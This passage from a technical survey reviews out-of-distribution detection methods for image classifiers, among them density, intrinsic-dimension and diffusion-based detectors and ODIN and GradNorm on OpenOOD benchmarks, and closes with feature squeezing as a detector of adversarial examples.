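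In the main MNIST test, one digit was familiar and the other nine were unfamiliar. When half the test images were unfamiliar, GPND reached an AUROC of 98.0% and an FPR95 of 8.9%, compared with 92.8% and 23.7% for the reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder. Applying GPND's score to a variational autoencoder gave 95.9% and 17.0%, so some of GPND's gain came from better training.

Pidhorskyi and colleagues also compared GPND with ODIN on CIFAR-100. Although GPND used no class labels, it did better on shrunk Tiny ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 15.0% against 44.3% for ODIN with a DenseNet. ODIN did better on the cropped version, with 17.3% against 33.2% for GPND. GPND had large advantages only on iSUN and on the shrunk versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, which OpenOOD excludes for their artifacts.

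### Approximate mass

GPND's score is a density, and generative models often give simple unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reason that such an image could sit on a narrow spike, with little probability around it. The density would then change rapidly nearby. Their score, approximate mass, therefore treats a steep log-density as a sign of unfamiliarity:

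$$s(x)=-\left\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\right\rVert_2$$

They tested it on JEM, a classifier trained so that its logits also define a density, $\log p(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}-\log Z$. Nobody can compute the constant $Z$ for a large network, but it doesn't depend on $x$, so it drops out of the gradient. The table gives AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10, first for the density and then for approximate mass. IGEBM is an earlier energy-based model.

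| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 5 → 95 | 55 → 46 | 57 → 29 |
| IGEBM | 63 → 84 | 50 → 55 | 70 → 66 |
| JEM | 67 → 83 | 67 → 82 | 75 → 79 |

Only JEM improved on all three datasets, but its ordinary MSP score did as well or better (89%, 87% and 79%). Grathwohl and colleagues themselves consider approximate mass unreliable for models such as Glow.

The standard Gaussian used earlier to explain typicality shows why the argument fails. The gradient of its log-density is zero at the origin, so the origin gets the best possible score although it is very untypical. The density there is high and flat, with no spike that would produce a large gradient nearby.

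*SCOPED* (2025) corrects for this by comparing the squared gradient norm with the curvature, measured as the negative trace of the Hessian of $\log p$. The two have the same average over samples from $p$. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, their ratio is $\lVert x\rVert^2/(D\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the ratio need not be 1 for other distributions, but reports that in practice it is consistent across familiar data.

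### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use the manifold's dimension instead of the density's slope. They start from the fact that probability is density times volume. Suppose a three-dimensional model puts 99.9% of its probability around a flat sheet and 0.1% around a distant line. Let the standard deviation be 1 in the directions along each, and 0.0001 in the others. The peak density is proportional to the probability divided by the product of the three standard deviations:

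$$\text{sheet: }\frac{0.999}{1\cdot1\cdot0.0001}\approx10^4,\qquad \text{line: }\frac{0.001}{1\cdot0.0001\cdot0.0001}=10^5$$

The line has ten times the density of the sheet but produces only one sample in a thousand. Similarly, a model trained on photographs can assign high density to images of house numbers without generating any.

The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of directions along the manifold at a point, which is two on the sheet and one on the line. Kamkari and colleagues estimate LID in a normalizing flow (an invertible network whose code is as long as the image) by counting the singular values of the Jacobian above a cutoff. In a diffusion model, they use the gradients of the log-density at slightly noisy copies of the image. These gradients point back towards the manifold, so the number of independent directions among them estimates how many directions lead off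 it. They subtract that number from $D$ to get the LID. They set the cutoff using only familiar training images.

Their detector flags an image if either its density or its LID is low. The AUROCs for flows, in percent, were:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Density | Approximate mass | LID | Density and LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3 | 51.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
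| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 98.7 |

LID works when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones, but ranks almost every pair wrongly when they are more complex. Density does the reverse, so combining the two can handle both cases. The results in the last column are somewhat optimistic because they use the combinations of the two thresholds that worked best on the test data. A deployed detector would need one pair fixed in advance.

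The combination only slightly improved detection of new classes of similar complexity. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised the flow's AUROC from 52.1% to 56.2%, and in the reverse direction from 49.0% to 49.1%. Kamkari and colleagues assume that the familiar and unfamiliar manifolds do not overlap, which is plausible for photographs and house numbers but less so for two sets of photographs. Their explanation also places the house numbers in a thin part of the model's learned manifold, so measuring distance from it would not detect them.

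### Why reconstruction error can be lower for unfamiliar images

The denoiser in a diffusion model estimates a clean image from a noisy one. A simple detector adds noise to a test image, denoises it, and treats a large difference from the original as evidence that the image lies off the manifold.

This error also depends on local dimension. If the manifold is nearly flat and the noise has a small variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel value, a good denoiser removes the noise perpendicular to the manifold. It can't remove the noise along the manifold, because an image shifted in that direction still looks valid. The expected squared error is therefore about $\sigma^2$ times the LID. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, that LID is a lower bound on the denoising loss, and uses the loss to estimate LID with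 little compute. Simple unfamiliar images can thus have low reconstruction errors as well as high densities.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that the error can mislead even when familiar and unfamiliar data have the same dimension. In its example, familiar points lie on two parallel sheets at heights 1 and −1, and unfamiliar points lie on a plane midway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts a height near 0. The squared error in height is then about 1 for familiar points and 0 for unfamiliar ones, although only the unfamiliar ones are off the manifold. With little noise, the denoiser moves each point to the nearer sheet, and the unfamiliar points correctly have the larger error.

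The denoiser's Jacobian can still distinguish the two groups. If $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\hat x(x_t)$ the ideal denoiser's output, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial\hat x}{\partial x_t}$$

The left side describes how widely the possible clean images spread. Near the midplane, a small change in the noisy point shifts the prediction from one sheet towards the other, so the derivative is large. Javid and colleagues prove that in this model, at every noise level, the total spread is larger on average for unfamiliar points than for familiar ones.

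### Detectors based on diffusion models

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the largest eigenvalues of this covariance as a detection score. They estimate these eigenvalues by nudging the noisy image in opposite directions and comparing the denoised results. They also argue that the average denoising error must be larger for unfamiliar images, but their proposition doesn't establish this because it compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to different data. Javid and colleagues split the difference in error into a nonnegative mismatch term and a term for how easy each dataset is to denoise. The second term can be negative enough to make the error smaller for unfamiliar images.

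DUO adds reconstruction error to a sensitivity score from inside the network. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how the features of one layer change, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of those changes. DiffPath follows an image along its path into noise and uses the gradient of the log-density and the rate at which it changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) applies a similar idea to medical images, using one model for several datasets. The AUROCs in DUO's comparison, in percent, include:

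| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs CelebA | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (DDPM-OOD) | 94.4 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 81.7 |
| DiffPath | 72.9 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| SCOPED | 65.8 | 55.3 | 44.6 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| EigenScore | 81.0 | 88.0 | 64.2 | 42.7 | 83.8 |
| DUO | 98.6 | 87.6 | 65.7 | 54.4 | 89.7 |

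Shoushtari and colleagues had reported a higher average for EigenScore, 86.9%. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where they reported 70.0%. Their own tests with fixed settings gave about 45% on that pair, so the 70.0% seems to depend on tuning. EigenScore is also slow. It takes 9.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, compared with 0.28 seconds for DUO.

The two Jacobian-based detectors are much better than the others on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but they only match the 87.2% reported for MSP in the FOLD study. In the reverse direction, they fall well short of MSP's 78.5%. The protocols differ, and unlike these detectors, MSP needs a classifier trained on labels.

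### New classes near the manifold and damaged images far from it

A photograph of a known class with a fifth of its pixels blacked out lies far from a manifold of clean photographs, even though its class hasn't changed. A clean photograph of an animal outside the known classes may lie close to the same manifold. A detector that measures only distance from the manifold would flag the first photograph and accept the second. Under a class-based benchmark, both decisions would be errors.

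Jaziri and colleagues built their diffusion detector, DISC, to tell such cases apart. At several noise levels, it compares the noisy image with its denoised version using pixel differences, perceptual similarity, texture and other measures, which gives a list of numbers instead of one score. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, different kinds of unfamiliar data can produce the same distribution of any single score, so no threshold on that score could separate them.

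For CIFAR-10, the "unfamiliar" images included butterflies and handwritten digits, but also flipped, partly blacked-out and adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, which still show known classes. DISC's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.6%, slightly below the Mahalanobis detector's 84.2%. On ImageNet it reached 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based detector. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind of shift could identify the kind from DISC's measurements with 71.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 70.8% achieved by combining ordinary detectors' scores. On ImageNet, the accuracy was 62.0% with DISC's measurements and 33.7% with the combined scores.

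DUO's design also favours detecting changes in appearance. It chooses which layer to measure by testing how well each one separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies. A rotated picture of a dog still shows a dog, so a layer that reacts strongly to rotation isn't necessarily good at detecting new animals.

The estimates themselves may be poor for unfamiliar images. *Geometry over Density* (2026) warns that a diffusion model's gradients are unreliable on such images because the model never trained on them. The variety of the training data probably matters too. Each of GPND's digit models learned a single digit, so most other digits lie off its manifold. A CIFAR-100 model must cover photographs of a hundred classes, and CIFAR-10's cars and animals may lie close to many of them. That would help explain why DUO's AUROC falls from 87.6% to 65.7% when the two datasets swap roles.

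## Benchmark results on near and far unfamiliar inputs

A detector's results depend on the network and test images as well as the method, so a fair comparison of methods uses the same network and images for each. Zhang and colleagues compare ODIN, GradNorm and many other detectors this way in OpenOOD v1.5. In their standard tests, neither ODIN nor GradNorm beats MSP on near-OOD images for any of the four training sets. ODIN usually beats MSP on far-OOD images, but so does the energy score, which needs no derivatives.

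### ODIN on held-out classes of CIFAR-100

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* already contains a hard case for ODIN. The experiment splits CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 for testing (CIFAR-20). Both parts contain the same kind of small photograph, so they differ only in their classes. The table gives MSP's result and then ODIN's, in percent, with patches of Tiny ImageNet pictures for comparison:

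| Network trained on CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20, FPR95 | CIFAR-20, AUROC | Cropped Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 → 81.1 | 76.6 → 77.8 | 72.9 → 22.7 |
| WRN-28-10 | 80.4 → 78.3 | 79.2 → 80.4 | 71.3 → 46.7 |
| WRN-40-4 | 82.4 → 78.4 | 76.8 → 78.1 | 68.3 → 34.3 |

On the DenseNet, ODIN lowered FPR95 by 50 percentage points for the cropped patches but by only three for the new classes. A system using ODIN would still accept about four out of five images from the new classes.

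Even the three points may be too optimistic, because Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images of the same 20 classes. The settings they could choose from included MSP, so ODIN was unlikely to do much worse than MSP.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the two sets of classes lying on the same manifold. As a check, they computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections of images. This distance was much smaller between CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 than between the other pairs, and detection tended to get worse as it shrank. It compares pixel values, though, so it doesn't measure how similarly the network represents the images.

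### ODIN and GradNorm in OpenOOD v1.5

Each entry in the next table gives the near-OOD AUROC and then the far-OOD AUROC, in percent. For the first three training sets, Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and averaged the results of three training runs. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single ResNet-50. The last row shows a strong feature-based method that takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and corrects it using the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

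| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 70.1 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

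ODIN scores 0.4 to 5.2 points lower than MSP on near-OOD images for every training set. It beats MSP on far-OOD images for every training set except CIFAR-10. GradNorm beats MSP only on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, a setting close to its original one. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm does little better than guessing, even on far-OOD images.

The energy score equals or beats ODIN in seven of the eight comparisons, which helps separate the effects of ODIN's temperature and step. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, the largest logit, a rough stand-in for ODIN at a high temperature without its step, had an AUROC of 87.5%, about the same as MSP. The step therefore probably caused most of the drop to ODIN's 82.9%, as Chen and colleagues also argue. On ImageNet-1K's far-OOD images, the largest logit reached 89.6%, so a high temperature could account for ODIN's whole advantage over MSP there.

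ODIN slightly beat MSP on CIFAR-20 but lost to it on every near-OOD test in OpenOOD. It lost even with the CIFAR networks, for which Zhang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using Tiny ImageNet photographs, which are near-OOD themselves. The results probably differ because OpenOOD's search, unlike Liang and colleagues', leaves out zero and very small steps, so it can't choose settings that keep ODIN close to MSP when the step does harm.

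Near-OOD images are also difficult for detectors that use no gradients. Relative Mahalanobis beats MSP by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet-1K, but does slightly worse on the other two datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector has a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6% on CIFAR-10 but only 71.1% on ImageNet-1K, five points below MSP. Zhang and colleagues found that progress on ImageNet-1K has been slower for near-OOD images than for far-OOD ones. They suggest that researchers have mostly developed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

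On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm outperforms MSP in the full-spectrum test, which adds damaged, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the familiar images. The added images lower near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% for MSP and from 73.0% to 62.7% for GradNorm, putting GradNorm slightly ahead. Its lead on far-OOD images is much larger, 83.5% against 72.3%. MSP's AUROC seems to drop more because the network assigns lower confidence to damaged images of known classes.

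### Artifacts and known objects in the test images

Some of ODIN's best early results came from flawed images. *CSI* (2020), which introduces a training method for novelty detection, reports that the shrunk LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images released with ODIN contain artifacts from incorrect resizing, which simple pixel statistics can detect. ODIN's FPR95 of 3.8% on shrunk LSUN, with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, may therefore partly reflect these artifacts rather than the scenes in the images. The *CSI* experiments use corrected versions.

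Known objects in supposedly unfamiliar images make detectors look worse than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected the Places scenes often used with ImageNet-1K and found a known class in 59.5% of the images. One scene category is "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and the underwater scenes often show scuba divers, another ImageNet class.

A perfect detector would treat the 59.5% of Places images that contain a known object as familiar. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, its FPR95 on Places would be about 57% (0.95 × 59.5%). *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* reports an FPR95 on Places of 60.9% for GradNorm and 81.4% for MSP. These are not ordinary error rates, because they count accepted images that contain a known object as errors and don't show how many such images there were.

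Contamination can also penalise better networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet-O picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges, which are a known class, and its high confidence counts as a detection error. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicts a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the benchmark counts the image as correctly flagged. On each of four contaminated test sets, removing the images with known objects lowered FPR95 more for the Mahalanobis detector than for MSP, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two.

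*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) repeats this kind of cleaning on 11 test sets and finds that average FPR95 falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. The change ranges from 0.7 points for a set of plant photographs to about 25 points for Species, a set of photographs of living things. The paper also introduces a harder test set, built from images in ImageNet-1K's validation set. Every combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 of at least 64.4% on it, so near-OOD detection remains difficult even after contaminated images are removed.

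OpenOOD's ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Contamination could limit even a perfect detector to about 79% on SSB-hard, and therefore to about 90% on the near-OOD average. MSP's average of 76.0% looks somewhat better against that limit, but MSP still reaches only 80.0% on NINCO, which contains no objects from known classes.

### How architecture changes the ranking

Most post-hoc detectors were designed for convolutional networks such as ResNets. Zhang and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Both classified ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 (about 81% compared with 76%) but were no better overall at OOD detection.

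Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, compared 18 detectors on the same three networks, though not ODIN. The table again gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, in percent:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 89.5 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 39.3 / 41.8 | 47.6 / 35.5 |
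| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.1 | 79.0 / 92.7 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7 / 86.2 | 80.0 / 92.6 | 78.2 / 92.3 |

GradNorm's AUROC falls below 50% on both transformers, so it tends to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. The feature norm is probably the cause, because GradNorm's other factor is a confidence measure closely related to MSP, which works about as well on the transformers as on the ResNet. But Shin and Kim did not test the two factors separately. Reversing GradNorm's ranking would give near-OOD AUROCs of only 60.7% and 52.4%, and the user would need to know in advance which networks need it.

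The Mahalanobis detector, unlike GradNorm, does better on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50 it is barely better than guessing for near-OOD images, but on ViT-B/16 it beats MSP by more than five points. The choice of network could therefore make either GradNorm or Mahalanobis look much better than the other.

Detectors that do well on photographs can fail on very simple images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of artificial image, including the all-black and all-white frames that a broken camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black and every white image, while MSP accepted none. Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

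### How training changes the ranking

The training recipe affects detection even when the architecture stays the same. Krumpl and colleagues found no detector that was best for all of their 56 ResNet-50s. Greater accuracy did not always improve detection, since recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, had a slightly lower average AUROC than the original recipe.

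Some changes to training improve near-OOD detection more than switching detectors usually does. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image. In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K tests, it raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points for MSP, but from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH, which removes most of a late layer's activations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach the network to ignore patterns that happen to appear with a class but aren't part of it.

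Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K also helps, especially for detectors that use features. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more accurate networks are not always better at detection. Networks pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet were among the most accurate in their study but surprisingly poor at detecting NINCO images.

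Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for patterns behind these changes in ranking. They tested 22 detectors, including GradNorm but not ODIN, on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. They grouped the test sets into near, middle and far by distance in CLIP's feature space rather than by hand. In each condition, they used rank tests to identify the detectors that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

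On the VGG-13 networks, the energy score and the largest logit were most often in the top group for near-OOD images. For more distant images, the most frequent top performers were detectors that compare features with class prototypes or decision boundaries. On the transformers, no family of detectors dominated on near-OOD images, and GradNorm reached the top group in only one transformer test, on far-OOD images for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. All these tests compare unfamiliar images only with correctly classified familiar ones, so flagging misclassified familiar images does not improve a detector's score.

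Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to choose detectors in advance, based on how tightly a network's features cluster by class. A predictor trained on VGG-13 networks worked well on ResNet-18s. For near-OOD images, its shortlist of detectors came 55% closer to the best possible result than always using the strongest single detector. But for ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlist was about as good as a random one of the same size. So a user with a transformer and no unfamiliar images to test on still has little basis for choosing a detector.

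### CLIP and other models trained on images and text

CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, by comparing each image with the class names. Zhang and colleagues found that it detected far-OOD images much better than a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, but neither was clearly better on near-OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP used in this way was not competitive with ordinary ImageNet classifiers on NINCO.

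Newer detectors built for CLIP do better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses "negative" texts in addition to the names of the known classes. The table compares its AUROCs, in percent, with those of MSP on ordinary ResNets in the FOLD study:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP, ResNet | Negative texts, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
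| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 80.0 | 84.2 |

The gains are between four and six points, but the compared systems differ in their networks and training data as well as their detectors. CLIP probably also saw many of the "unfamiliar" objects during training, so they are new only in that they are missing from the list of class names. Near-OOD images remain harder to detect. The CLIP detector reached 96.7% on Textures and 100% on handwritten digits, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 60.9%.

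Other 2026 results give reasons not to generalise from one such model. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that detectors rank differently on CLIP than on two similar models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on a task with almonds, and CLIP also classified the images poorly. The paper concludes that such models inevitably fail on specialised datasets unlike their training data.

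*Vision Also You Need* (2026) introduces MM-OOD, a detector that prompts a multimodal language model (one that accepts both images and text) in several rounds. In near-OOD tests on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small subsets of ImageNet, MM-OOD consistently beat the energy score and an earlier zero-shot method. Those subsets have far fewer classes than ImageNet-1K, so the result doesn't show how well MM-OOD would detect the near-OOD images in OpenOOD.

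### Shared features

Near-OOD detection may be poor because new classes activate the features the network learned for known ones. For example, a network trained on cats but not dogs may respond to dogs with features it learned for cats. According to Shin and Kim, far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the directions in feature space that are characteristic of their predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them about as much as familiar images do.

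They then tested whether near-OOD images still have unusual positions along those directions. For each class, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They kept the 16 directions that the class activates most. Let $u$ be the image's normalised features along the 16 directions of its predicted class $\hat y$, and let $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\Sigma_{\hat y}$ be the mean and covariance of that class's training images. Their signal is

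$$z(x)=(u-\mu_{\hat y})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1}\,(u-\mu_{\hat y})$$

Using each class's own covariance can make a large difference. Suppose a class has only two such directions, uncorrelated and with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an image differs from the class mean by 1 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. Its score is $1^2+5^2=26$, because 0.5 is five standard deviations in the second direction. If a covariance shared by all classes gave both directions a standard deviation of 1, the score would be $1^2+0.5^2=1.25$.

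Shin and Kim added $z$ at half weight to a version of the Mahalanobis detector that normalises the features, and then varied the parts. The near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet-1K, in percent, were:

| Added signal | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| Random directions, each class's own covariance | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 |
| Most active directions, shared covariance | 80.6 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
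| Most active directions, each class's own covariance | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

The last layer therefore contains some information about near-OOD images that the detector did not use, and the gain depends on choosing the right directions. Adding $z$ also raised the near-OOD AUROC of all 18 detectors on all seven networks tested. But the gains in the table are at most 3.5 points, and none of the 18 detectors exceeded 81.6% on these three networks even with $z$ added. These results support the explanation that near-OOD images share most, but not all, of their features with known classes.

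### Equal confidence

Another possible reason is that near-OOD images receive the same logits as familiar ones, and their gradients don't differ enough to tell them apart. The direct evidence comes from Enevoldsen and colleagues, who found that familiar and new images with equal logits responded almost equally to a gradient step, but they tested only one dataset and one small type of network.

Parameter gradients of earlier layers might still separate such images. Wu et al. and Seleznova et al. both found these gradients useful, but they reported ordinary AUROCs and did not compare images with equal logits or features.

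### Labels that the images do not determine

Liang and colleagues chose the 20 held-out classes of CIFAR-100 at random, and a different draw would have made some of the same photographs familiar. The held-out photographs therefore share no feature that marks them as unfamiliar, and any difference between them and the familiar ones must come from the network's training. MSP's AUROC of 77% to 79% shows that training does create a difference, since guessing would give 50%. A detector that measures only how natural a photograph looks cannot detect this difference.

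Benchmark designers also have to decide how broad each class is. Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded the Sumatran orangutan from NINCO because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", although one of the class's other names refers only to the Bornean species. They included the Galápagos fur seal because it is not a sea lion. The best detector in their study, Mahalanobis on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of the fur seal images and 84% of the doughnut images, which the network often misclassified as bagels.

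The images nevertheless contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. A vision transformer trained on the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, identified 92% of the images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. ImageNet-1K's labels, by contrast, do not require a network to preserve this distinction.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to treat a collection of outside images as unfamiliar. In OpenOOD, it raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%, a much larger gain than any post-hoc detector achieved. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the outside images and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to separate near-OOD images from familiar ones when it trains on suitable examples, but not that this ability would extend to other new classes.

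A more direct test would be to train many networks with different classes held out, then compare the same image's scores from networks that were trained on its class and networks that weren't. This would remove the effect of some photographs being harder than others.

### Poor scores and uninformative gradients

A low AUROC shows that one score fails, but the gradient behind it may still contain useful information. The clearest case is GradNorm, which reduces the last-layer gradient to a single length that is almost useless for a CIFAR-10 network in OpenOOD. GradPCA uses the gradient's direction and reached 86.3% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with a network trained from scratch. The two methods used different networks and differentiated different outputs, so the comparison is loose, but the gap of more than 30 points is too large for near-OOD images alone to explain.

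Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier improved GradNorm on their fine-tuned transformers without changing the network. They replaced each image's features with an approximation built from the main directions of its predicted class, then computed GradNorm as usual. GradNorm improved in 25 of 32 comparisons and was in the top group in four conditions instead of one. The original score evidently included feature variation irrelevant to the predicted class.

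As Igoe and colleagues argued, GradNorm's successes do not show that a detector needs gradients. Its failures are also weak evidence against gradients in general, because its usual version uses gradients from only the last layer.

The other steps and objectives that Enevoldsen and colleagues tried also did not improve on the original logit, which makes it harder to blame ODIN's near-OOD failure on the score alone. PRO outperformed MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, which shows that the input gradient is useful in some networks, but its gains nearly disappeared on training sets with more classes.

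## Detecting adversarial examples by noise response and input squeezing

Nobody chose the images in the OOD benchmarks to get past a particular detector. An adversarial example is different, because someone made it in order to fool a network. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define it as a misclassified image $x'$ that an attacker makes by changing a correctly classified image $x$ by a limited amount:

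$$\hat y(x')\ne\hat y(x),\qquad d(x,x')\le\epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. A common choice for $d$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Other choices are the Euclidean length of the whole change and the number of altered pixels.

An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the detector has to identify when the alteration, rather than the cat, determines the network's output.

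A detector that flags 99% of naturally unfamiliar images misses the other 1% by chance, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. A detection rate measured on attacks that ignore the detector therefore doesn't show how well it would do against this attacker. Measuring that requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector.

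### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the network's prediction before and after the image loses some detail. Xu and colleagues reason that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. Their detector does the following:

1. Run the network on the image and record the class probabilities.
2. Make several simplified ("squeezed") copies and run the network on each.
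3. For each copy, add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
4. Flag the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold that about 5% of unaltered images exceed.

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. To keep $b$ bits of a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1, it computes

$$v_{\mathrm{sq}}=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,v\big)}{2^b-1}$$

Rounded to four bits, 0.62 becomes 9/15, or 0.60. If an attacker has raised the value to 0.63, it still rounds to 0.60, so the change disappears. A rise to 0.64 gives 10/15, or 0.67, which makes the change larger. Rounding therefore removes many small changes and enlarges a few, which can break up a pattern that depends on all of them together.

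Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window. If a 2 × 2 window contains 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and an altered value of 1.0, the result is 0.3, because Xu and colleagues take the higher of the two middle values. This removes the bright spot. Median smoothing works against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, which rounding can't undo. For colour images, they add a third squeezer, which averages similar patches from different parts of the picture.

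Suppose an altered image of a cat has probabilities of (0.05, 0.02, 0.93) for cat, dog and truck, and squeezing changes them to (0.85, 0.05, 0.10). The changes add up to 0.80 + 0.03 + 0.83 = 1.66. For an unaltered image of a cat, squeezing might change (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the changes add up to 0.20. The CIFAR-10 detector's threshold is 1.14, so it would flag only the altered image.

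Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which took the detector into account. The detection rates cover only attacks that fooled the network:

| Data | Threshold | Attacks detected (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2 | 4.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5 | 4.9 | 95.7 |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9 | 8.3 | 94.2 |

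The thresholds differ so much because squeezing hardly affects the predictions for ordinary digits but changes those for some ordinary photographs. Half of the summed change is the share of probability that moves between classes. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the probability must move for the detector to flag an input, compared with about 0.15% on MNIST.

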